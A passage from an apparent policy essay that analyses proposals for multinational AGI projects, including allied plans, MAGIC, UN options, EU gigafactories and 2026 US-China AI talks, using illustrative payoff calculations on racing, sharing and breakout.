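To see how such a threat might work, suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of beating China to AGI, and values winning alone at 100 and coming second at 20. Going alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. Sharing control and profits with allies reduces the value of winning to 90, so a joint project is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76, and the United States prefers to go alone.

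If the allies responded by withholding equipment and starting their own programme, America's chance would fall to 60 per cent and going alone would be worth only 68. Washington should share if it thinks the allies are more likely than not to carry out this threat. If they asked for less, so that a shared victory was worth 95 to America, the joint project would be worth 80 and a one-in-four chance would be enough. This fits MacAskill's remark that the threats needn't be particularly credible, because his plan asks so little of Washington.

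If the allies asked for little, they would reach an agreement more easily but get fewer of the rights that might make them feel safe.

Carrying out the threat would intensify the race. Another well-funded programme would compete for the same chips, and a Western coalition that had quarrelled with Washington might be less careful than either. Selling weights to China would help the rival the project was meant to beat. Even preparing the threat could look like the start of a race, since a government that buys chips as a bargaining tool can later train a model on them.

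Whether allies form a joint project also depends heavily on what leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they will mostly argue about costs. If they expected an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself extremely fast, the allies would have more reason to take desperate measures and America would have more reason to pay for their support. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an explosion, but he considers that expectation the less likely of the two.

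### Middle powers outside the project

France, Italy, India and Brazil aren't founders in MacAskill's plan. They could buy a share as ordinary members, accept the benefits of good standing, or try to build their own AGI.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that buys foreign AI gives the supplier a chance to copy its data, withhold the best systems or cut off the service. A country that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. The paper's 29 contributors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. They were mainly thinking of American and Chinese systems, but countries outside an allied project would face the same choice.

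Good standing would give these countries cheap but restricted access to the project's models and some of the profits. That makes second place more attractive, so a country with little chance of winning would have good reason to accept. But the country would then depend on the members' opinion of it. Under the draft treaty, members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country was in good standing, and a country that lost that status would also lose all AI-related trade. The more its hospitals, banks and ministries relied on the project's models, the harder it would be for the country to defy the members on other issues.

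Leaders of middle powers already talk in these terms. *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. In December the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said America and China had both restricted access to leading technology over the previous year. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports that she wanted Europe to invest where dependence was most dangerous.

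A middle power can reduce its dependence without trying to build AGI. Chatham House suggests specialising in one part of the supply chain, so that other countries need something from it in return. Brookings proposes that middle powers commit to buying one another's AI products, which would give their companies reliable customers. They could do this within American initiatives such as Pax Silica, which deals with technology supply chains, and outside them where they needed more independence. Like the sovereign AI programmes, these measures are meant more to protect against the risks of dependence than to win the race to AGI.

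Abecassis and colleagues think these countries should go further and build leading models together. They compare four strategies:

| Strategy | Capability | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak | Low at first, with continuing dependence |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind, perhaps more later | Better, but some dependence remains | Low |
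| Back national companies | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial | High for each country |
| Build jointly | Competitive with the best, if members pool resources | Strong | Shared |

The comparison is too favourable to joint development because the last row describes a plan, while the other three describe things countries already do. Still, allies have good reason to share the expense of training a model, since it costs the same however many people use it. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries outside America and China, so a joint laboratory could try to recruit many of them.

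Getting enough compute would be the hardest part. According to the *Blueprint*, America had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, in October 2025. China had 231,000, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000 combined. If the other six G7 countries pooled their compute, they would have about 7 per cent of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues expect planned data centres and more efficient methods to make up much of the difference. They cite DeepSeek, which came close to the leaders while spending less, though it hasn't overtaken them.

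Such a consortium could intensify or ease the race. If it came close enough to the frontier to alarm Washington or Beijing, it would add a third competitor. If it stayed a little behind and sold reliable models widely, it would give other countries another supplier and less reason to build their own. The *Blueprint* calls for the more provocative version, in which members match or even pass the frontier.

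### Which consortia have money behind them

The *Blueprint* was written by people at universities, research institutes and other organisations, and no government has funded its plan. Governments have backed several European projects, but these are smaller or have different aims.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory that will combine public computing with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that its first phase should bring together resources worth more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. Some of this will be computing time and engineering help rather than cash. One of the main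 partners is AMD, an American chip company, which shows how hard it is for Europe to become independent quickly.

The seven governments are also considering providing 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. If they were all H100s, they would amount to roughly 1 per cent of the American total in the *Blueprint*. The laboratory plans to study models of the physical world, new ways for machines to learn, and tools for science. It will start work in 2027 and admit more countries, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. At the launch, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europe could win the AI race. EFAI's budget suggests that it is more a research institute than a serious attempt to reach AGI first.

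The "CERN for AI" label applies most directly to the gigafactories, the very large data centres in the European Union's InvestAI plan. The European Commission (2025) called them "akin to a CERN for AI" when it announced the plan. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that companies and governments could bid for up to seven, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Construction should start later that year, with operations expected within 18 months.

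The largest gigafactories would eventually have at least four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now. If that refers to Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 of them, each site would have about 100,000. That would be enough for serious AI development, but businesses, universities and public bodies would rent space on the machines for many separate programmes, whereas CERN's members run one research programme together. A later coalition could still take over some of the sites for a single training run, so the gigafactories make an "Airbus for AGI" more plausible than it was in 2024.

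Other European efforts are spreading money and computing time across the continent. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The model must work in all 24 official EU languages, according to Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026). The commentary *Sovereign Compute* puts the prize at up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year and notes that the strategy now depends heavily on one consortium. Nineteen EU countries have also designed a joint industrial project on AI, coordinated by Germany. Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun* says that 11 of them would provide state aid and begin sending their plans to the Commission for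 review in September 2026.

CERN itself also works on AI, though only for science. It is developing a large physics model with the French company Mistral under an EU scheme called RAISE, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. The scheme relies largely on in-kind contributions, and its supporters include Nvidia and Google DeepMind.

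Outside Europe's official programmes, a group of laboratories and cloud companies has pooled computers in several countries to run Apertus, an open Swiss language model. A commentary in the Dhaka Courier presents this as a step towards an Airbus for AI. But the group shares the work of answering users' questions, which is much easier to divide than training a leading model. One of the companies involved is also American (Amazon).

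None of the government-backed efforts is openly trying to build AGI, and no government has yet agreed to pay for the project the *Blueprint* proposes. The *Blueprint* projects that the leading data centre of 2028 will cost about $20.6 billion, roughly twice the public money set aside for all the gigafactories. These programmes therefore give neither Washington nor Beijing much reason to hurry. For now, they mainly give middle powers some protection and a better position in negotiations.

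### China outside the project

Belfield first argues that a joint project would reassure rivals by easing their fear of a surprise attack. A single leader could secretly decide to use a national project's advanced AI against China, but in a joint project that leader would have to persuade allied governments and companies, which would be hard to do in secret.

A joint project would also produce evidence that China could use. Partners paying for a training run would want to know its start date, length, compute needs and data, and would ask for risk assessments and test results. Belfield thinks the project could pass some of this to China, with sensitive details removed. Increasing investment step by step would also make it less likely that a member was hiding a second project of similar size. In time, the project could admit inspectors or use remote monitoring, drawing on decades of arms-control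 experience.

A joint project among allies would be an improvement on a secret American laboratory. But the allies can only prevent a surprise attack if they have some control over the system, and Belfield's design gives them very little. The United States makes the decisions and guards the data centres, so once the system was ready, an American president could use it without asking Japan or Britain. MacAskill's plan offers China more protection, because deployment needs the consent of six founders, though even that rule would fail if the United States seized the equipment. The United States would be most reluctant to give up the powers that the allies would need to be a credible check on it.

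Beijing may also doubt that the allies would object. Most of the founding members MacAskill proposes have defence treaties with the United States, so Chinese officials might expect them to help Washington more than to check it. Training records also wouldn't show what the members planned to do with AGI. They could use it openly, over several years, to weaken China's economy or its position in Asia.

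More partners would give China's spies more people to recruit. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. A project with many leaks might frighten Beijing less, because Beijing would know what was happening inside. But the leaks might also give China the model weights and a better chance of overtaking the allies.

The same advantages that give America reason to invite allies could make China feel encircled. The founding countries in MacAskill's proposal control much of the chip supply chain, and he suggests that the project could get suppliers to commit not to sell to countries that are not in good standing, potentially including China and Russia. The project might also become the only buyer of the most advanced chips. If it also made training runs up to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, China would see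 most of the rich democracies combining to get far ahead while cutting off its means of catching up. Belfield accepts that his proposed partnership would extend China's present exclusion from the frontier, and that China could feel its security and system of government were under threat.

Such a bloc might stop China from racing without making anyone safer. Suppose China values winning at 100 and second place at nothing, and would speed up only for an expected gain above 15. If speeding up raised its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, the expected gain would be 30 and China would go ahead. If the bloc's hold on chips reduced that increase to 10 points, the expected gain would be 10 and China would not. But China would have as much reason as before to sabotage the bloc, because the value of sabotage in the earlier example didn't depend on the rival's own chance of winning. Even if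 China gave up on catching up, it could still blockade Taiwan, which would cut off the allies' best chips.

An allied project would probably alarm China less than an American one with the same lead and the same policy on chips, because more people outside Washington would know what it was doing. But the lead and the policy are unlikely to stay the same, since allies are valuable to Washington largely because they would help it extend its lead and tighten restrictions on chips. Nobody has tested whether the reassurance would outweigh the alarm caused by a longer lead and tighter restrictions.

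MacAskill acknowledges that one drawback of his plan, compared with a global project under the United Nations, is that it is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". He still prefers his plan because he thinks it is more feasible, expects it to make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and wants to avoid deadlock in the Security Council. He also wants outsiders to benefit enough that they have less reason to steal or race. Access in return for not training frontier models might be a generous offer to Brazil, but it could look like an ultimatum to China, which already has an industry close to the frontier.

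China could accept the invitation to join later, but it would have little power. Even if it bought the entire 23 per cent of equity on sale, it would fall short of the third of the votes needed to block a major decision, and it would have no part in the founders' test. It would need the project's approval to train its largest models, and the United States and its allies could still direct the project against China's wishes.

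## A joint project that includes both the United States and China

Unlike the allied designs, a joint project between the United States and China would make China a founding member, on terms both governments accepted. Neither country would then have to fear that the other alone would control AGI. This arrangement addresses a race between adversaries most directly, but it also requires the most from them, and neither government has publicly offered to join one.

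### How shared ownership could end the race

In RAND's game, a country speeds up to improve its chance of coming first. If the United States and China owned a project jointly, they would get the same system on the same day. Cutting corners would bring that day forward for both and expose both to the same danger, so neither would gain an advantage over the other.

A joint project would also make openness less risky. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competing teams tend to take more risks when they know how capable their competitors are. American and Chinese scientists in one laboratory would know how far the work had got, but they would have no competing systems to rush out. Each government would have its own people inside, so it wouldn't have to infer the other's progress from chip purchases and construction sites.

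A joint project would end the race between the United States and China only if both countries closed their independent programmes. If each kept a national laboratory, they would continue to race alongside the joint project, and each would suspect the other of keeping its best ideas for its own laboratory.

To remove the incentive to race, the United States and China would have to control the AGI's use together, and neither could keep a private copy. Splitting the profits wouldn't be enough, because China could receive half the income and still fear that an American president would turn the system against it.

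### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. They suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it, and that every other country should be able to join. The laboratory would need a secure site in a neutral country. They give Singapore as an example, partly because it has strong relations with both powers.

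Members would ban training runs above a certain size outside the project. Cloud companies would have to block such runs, governments would check one another's enforcement, and export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, and would lower it as training methods improved. Governments that regulate AI by compute have since settled on thresholds near 10²⁶, a hundred times higher, for deciding which models need extra oversight. A ban at the level proposed in 2023 would now stop work at many more companies than it would have then.

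MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build versions that it could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded; otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence. Its first products would be scientific and medical advances from specialised systems, which it would share among the members. A laboratory this cautious would quickly fall behind in an open race, so the plan depends on the ban on work elsewhere. For this reason, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute.

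The plan is weaker at letting each power see the other's work. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, on systems without internet access, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The laboratory would vet its results before sharing them even with researchers from member countries, because a method that made small models more capable could make large ones much more dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues think that countries would have good reason to join even without access to the research. That may be true of a country with no AI programme to give up, but the United States and China would each be closing a leading industry, and would surely want their own inspectors inside.

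Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether such a scheme is politically feasible, and they give no voting rules. They think it could start with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development, followed by a treaty. The United States would therefore have to stop before knowing whether China would, which is the step a country in a trust dilemma is least willing to take.

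### A project under the United Nations

Forethought accepts that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than its own plan. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto in the Security Council, so Russia could block a project that the United States and China both wanted. If every country had one vote instead, small states could outvote the two that had supplied most of the chips and researchers. The founders could write a treaty that gave vetoes only to the United States and China, but then the UN would add little except its name.

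The UN comes up more often in plans to regulate AI than in plans to build it. Belfield notes that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General was among those who proposed an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. France's national AI commission has recommended a World AI Organisation to set binding standards. Bodies like these would supervise separate programmes, so America and China would still compete.

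### What later plans kept

Later plans for building AGI jointly have mostly kept the idea of a dominant project and dropped China as a founder.

| | MAGIC | Belfield's partnership | Forethought's Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's place | Possible founder | Left out | Invited to join later |
| Leading AI work elsewhere | Banned | Legal, but short of the best chips | Banned for members, and other countries get benefits for holding back |
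| Pace | Each step waits for proof of safety | A larger training run every year or two | Training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise |
| Data centres | One site in a neutral country | In the United States | Half in the United States, the rest in other founding countries |

The monopoly also has a different purpose in each proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues want a ban so that everyone can go slowly, while MacAskill wants the members to get far enough ahead that they can slow down near the end. China might accept a ban that it had helped to write and that applied equally to America, but it has much less reason to accept one that its rivals wrote while they built larger data centres.

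### Why the leader might refuse

In the earlier example, an 80 per cent chance of beating China made competing worth 84 to America. If China also values winning at 100 and coming second at 20, competing is worth 36 to China, for a total of 120. Suppose a joint project would be worth 130 in total because the two countries would stop duplicating each other's work. (All these numbers are invented.) An equal split would give each country 65, which China would accept but America would refuse because it expects 84 from competing.

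An unequal split could leave both countries better off than competing, for example if America got 90 and China 40. But governments also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, because the rival might turn its gains into military power. One way to represent this is to subtract a fraction k of the rival's payoff from each country's own, much as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* does with capability. The table shows how much of the 130 America could receive without leaving either country worse off than under competition.

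| Weight on the rival's payoff (k) | Least America would accept | Most China would let America have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 91 |
| 1 | 89 | 89 |

The range of deals that both countries would prefer to competing shrinks as k rises. When k is 1, each country cares only about the gap between them. Competing gives America an expected advantage of 48, and any deal that is better than competing for one country is worse for the other.

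Fear of a catastrophe wouldn't help in that case. If a disaster did H of harm to each country, it would lower each country's score by only (1 − k)H, which is zero when k is 1. Only an extraordinarily single-minded government would think this way about a disaster that could kill its own citizens. But a milder concern with relative gains could still keep America out of a joint project. If racing also did 30 of expected harm to each country, competing would be worth only 54 to America, and America would accept the equal split of 65 if it ignored China's payoff. With k at 0.5, competing would score 51 and the equal split only 32.5, so America would refuse.

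A joint project is much easier to arrange when neither country is clearly ahead, and a larger American lead makes it harder. If each country had an even chance of winning, competing would be worth 60 to each, and both would prefer the 65 from a joint project at any k below 1.

President Trump gave the leading country's argument against a joint project on 26 September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." He put the lead at a year or more, and added that a leader doesn't open up its work to the other side. Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's average was about seven months, and Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7 per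 cent ahead in one set of ratings in March 2026. Global Times is state-run and has reason to choose a flattering measure, and a gap in ratings is hard to convert into months. America's decision on a joint project will still depend on what its president believes about the lead.

China might also refuse. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If China in the example put its chance of winning at 40 per cent while America still put its own at 80, China would want at least 52 and America at least 84. Together they would want 136 from a project worth 130, even if neither cared about relative gains.

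Offering the United States a larger share could persuade it to join, but the larger that share, the closer China would come to being the junior partner. Joint ownership would then do less to remove China's fear of coming second.

### What each side would learn

Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese AI project "neither feasible nor desirable" because of AI's military uses and the risk of espionage. He acknowledges, however, that rivals have worked together on the International Space Station and on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France.

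Members of a joint laboratory would learn how to build AGI even if nobody stole anything, and the country that was behind would usually learn more. If the project broke up before it built AGI, its members could resume the race with better-trained scientists and a smaller gap between them.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives an example of how cooperation can help a future competitor without theft. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in 1998, and its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning. The laboratory gave experience to a future competitor, but it also produced research that helped American companies. A secret AGI project would share its discoveries less widely, and its members would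 worry more about who benefited more.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's scientists sign agreements not to do similar work after they leave. A Chinese or American court might enforce such an agreement against a scientist who joined a private company. It would be much less likely to enforce it if the scientist's own government wanted to hire them for a secret programme.

The two countries could share safety research with less risk than building AGI together. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. Joint work on testing, for example, might make both countries' systems safer and reveal less about how to make them more capable. But it couldn't end the race by itself, because it wouldn't settle who builds AGI first.

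Belfield's objections are strongest if the goal is to prevent China from getting advanced AI. China having learned to build AGI would matter less to someone who mainly wants to end the race, as long as China no longer wanted to build it alone.

### Weapons and vetoes

A joint project could promise to do no military work, but the AGI it built could still be used for military purposes. AGI that could design medicines and write software could also help design drones or plan cyberattacks. Both countries could monitor what people asked the system to do if it ran only at the joint site, but if each took a copy home, neither would know how the other was using it. MAGIC's plan to begin with specialised systems for science would only postpone this problem.

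Each power would also want a veto, because it would fear that third countries might side with its rival in a majority vote. Vetoes would reassure both governments but could easily stall the project. ITER, a fusion project that pools the resources of many countries, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies are on course to overtake it. Delays to a joint AGI project would matter less if nobody else were allowed to build AGI. But if companies or other states were catching up, the members would soon be tempted to leave.

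The effect of a veto depends on what it blocks. If both powers must approve each new training run, a disagreement stops the work and neither gets ahead. Belfield describes chips that would start a job only once every party had approved it. But if both must agree before a run can be stopped, a disagreement could keep a dangerous one going. A joint project meant to prevent haste would therefore require both powers to agree to continue and let either one order a halt.

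Either government could stop a joint project to get its way on something else, such as Taiwan or tariffs. At their September summit, the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, so a project that needed both governments to keep renewing their consent for years would be unstable.

### Agreed limits on separate programmes

The two countries could instead keep their own programmes and agree on limits, such as a maximum size for training runs or compulsory tests before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional safety treaty. Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese laboratory but favours an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor countries' compliance, and help to share access to AI. The agency would build on the international AI summits, which China has attended, and could start by checking whether companies had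 kept their published promises. It would try to make frontier AI development safer without preventing it.

Agreed limits on AGI development would avoid many of the difficulties of a joint project. Neither country would have to reveal its designs or get permission for every use, and the United States could keep some of its lead. But each country would still be tempted to break the agreement to gain the first-mover advantage. Limits would need enforcement to overcome that temptation, while a joint project would reduce it by giving both countries a share in the result. Both approaches would require some way to detect secret programmes.

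The choice of limit also affects who gains from it. If the United States is nine months ahead and both countries agree to stop at the level it has already reached, China can catch up in nine months, provided it has enough chips. If both instead agree to work at half speed, China will need 18 months to cover the same ground. The United States therefore has reason to prefer an equal slowdown, and China a fixed ceiling. A ceiling that let China catch up might be easier to maintain, because the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model had the most reason to break a pause. But the United States would have to give up its lead before knowing whether the agreement would last.

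An agreement could also limit what the winner does with AGI. For example, each country could promise never to use it against the other's nuclear forces. That would make coming second less frightening, but only if the loser believed the winner would keep its promise.

Belfield would combine the agency he proposes with an agreement among the countries that control the chip supply chain. Those countries could withhold advanced chips from places that refused to follow safety rules. This would give the rules some force, but it might also make Beijing suspect that common standards were another reason to deny it chips.

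### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. One difficulty was that the two sides sent different kinds of people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the American delegation consisted of technical experts, while China's included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington was more concerned with national security and the technology itself.

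More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Both countries can pursue that goal without giving up anything in their competition with each other. In an interview for Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, since the governments did not trust each other.

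On the first day of the Washington summit, Trump expected no new guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claiming that China agreed. The summit did formally establish the dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gave the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and announced a separate channel for reporting AI incidents.

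The incident channel would work something like a hotline. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. The experts VOA consulted did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation.

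Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, a clear change from September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when they would apply. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military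 AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Bessent said that these safeguards would not affect competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the latest American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met.

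These talks could still prevent a war. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate escalation, and a quick call through the incident channel might prevent that mistake. But the talks do little to change either country's reasons to race. Under the military agreement, a human could still order an attack planned by AGI, so coming second would be nearly as bad for China as before. Exchanging test methods might reduce the harm from rushed development, but it wouldn't stop either country from rushing.

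Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that even good safety talks need agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on what the leaders agree to. Without such agencies, the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process".

### What China has offered

At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against the dangers of AI. He said that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency. Xi has thus publicly treated loss of control as a serious concern. His remark does not commit China to slowing down, or to any particular response if one of its own companies came close to building a system that it couldn't control.

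Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had also expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its companies' most advanced models enough. If Beijing thinks an American AI accident could hurt China, it has a reason to want limits on American AI even if it doesn't expect an attack. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wants the two countries to cooperate on practical safety measures while they compete. She writes as a scholar, so her views are not necessarily the government's, but they are close to what the two governments are now attempting.

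China has addressed its largest institutional proposal to all countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for an international organisation to promote cooperation in developing and regulating AI, and China offered to host the organisation in Shanghai. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025) reports that Li warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies, and promised to share open-source technology and expertise, especially with developing countries.

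The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began work on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members. It has since grown to 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. China's foreign ministry says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump, by contrast, said in Shenzhen that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

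WAICO might make second place more acceptable to its members by giving them Chinese models and training. A country such as Brazil could then have less reason to build its own leading models, much as it would if it accepted the benefits of good standing in MacAskill's plan. But WAICO is not a version of MAGIC, because nothing in China's public proposals would close its own laboratories or have American and Chinese scientists build one AGI under joint control. Offering to share open models is also different from offering to share the best model, which might be worth far more to its owner if kept secret.

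The United States has meanwhile been expanding Pax Silica, its partnership on AI supply chains, which had 26 signatories by November. The Standard compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but acknowledges that the comparison is limited. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

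## What would keep members and outsiders from building alone

Whether or not China joined, a joint project would have to withstand four threats. A state could run a hidden AGI programme. Spies could steal the model weights. A member could break out, which means leaving or cheating on the project and using what it learned there to build alone. The country hosting the data centres could seize them once they had produced AGI. Each threat has its own proposed remedies, some of which conflict with one another.

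### Benefits for states that hold back

Benefits give outsiders a reason not to start their own programme, and less reason to steal. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a country is in good standing only if it has verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission, and has not attacked a member through cyberattacks or otherwise. Forethought's plan offers such countries access, trade and profits. It also promises that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and that each country will get a fair share of any resources that AGI makes newly valuable.

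The profits might not amount to much for any one country. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. If nearly every country qualified, Brazil would own roughly 0.16 per cent of the project and China a little under 1 per cent. Brazil might care more about access to the models than about profits, and China more about its sovereignty. But the promise on sovereignty would be the hardest to enforce against a project that had built superintelligence.

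Under the draft treaty, only members are entitled to buy frontier chips. A country that accepted good standing might therefore lack the equipment to start again if the project broke its word.

### How much trust a promise needs

The state in the earlier example values building AGI first at 100. An independent programme would cost it 15 and have a 30 per cent chance of winning, so by the rule that compares p(A − B) with c, it builds unless it expects second place to be worth at least 50. Suppose a joint project promises it a share worth 60, and that it would get only 5 if the project broke the promise. If q is the chance that the project keeps its word, holding back is worth

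60q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 55q

Now suppose the project offers the share to every country, whatever that country does. A state that builds alone and loses still has its claim, so its programme is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (5 + 55q) − 15 = 18.5 + 38.5q

Holding back is the better choice only if q is at least about 0.82, and few governments would trust a rival that much.

If building alone forfeits the share, a state that tries and loses gets 5. Its programme is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 − 15 = 18.5, and a q of about 0.25 is enough to make the state hold back. The project achieves this only by making the share conditional, without offering more or becoming more trustworthy.

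The table adds two harder cases. In one, the project has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the state's programme and withholds the share only if it notices. In the other, a member starts building alone after learning enough inside the project to raise its chance of winning to 50 per cent and cut its costs to 5.

| What happens if the state builds alone | Value of its programme | Lowest q at which it holds back |
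|---|---|---|
| It keeps its claim to the share | 18.5 + 38.5q | 0.82 |
| It forfeits the share if the project notices (50% chance) | 18.5 + 19.25q | 0.38 |
| It always forfeits the share | 18.5 | 0.25 |
| It breaks out with p = 0.5 and c = 5, and forfeits the share | 47.5 | 0.77 |

A joint project could therefore need much more trust from its members than from outsiders, because membership teaches them how to do without it.

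These figures are invented. They assume that the state cares only about its average payoff and not about risk, that losing the race after forfeiting its share is as bad as being cheated out of that share, and that nobody attacks anybody. They also leave out any extra danger of catastrophe from another programme.

The calculation also assumes that a betrayed state can't restart its programme in time. If it could, with the same odds and costs as before, a broken promise would leave it with 18.5 instead of 5. Waiting would then be worthwhile whenever building alone forfeits the share, however small the chance of receiving the 60. So a cautious government would want to keep its laboratories and chips in reserve. But it would also need them for a breakout, and other members could reasonably ask why it was keeping them.

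### Control of the chip supply

Restricting chips makes both a hidden programme and a breakout harder, because a member can take its knowledge home but still needs chips to use it. Belfield models his proposed agreement among chip suppliers on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would begin with a unique identifier for every advanced chip and a registry of owners. Later steps would add a record of each transfer, random audits, and security features in the chips.

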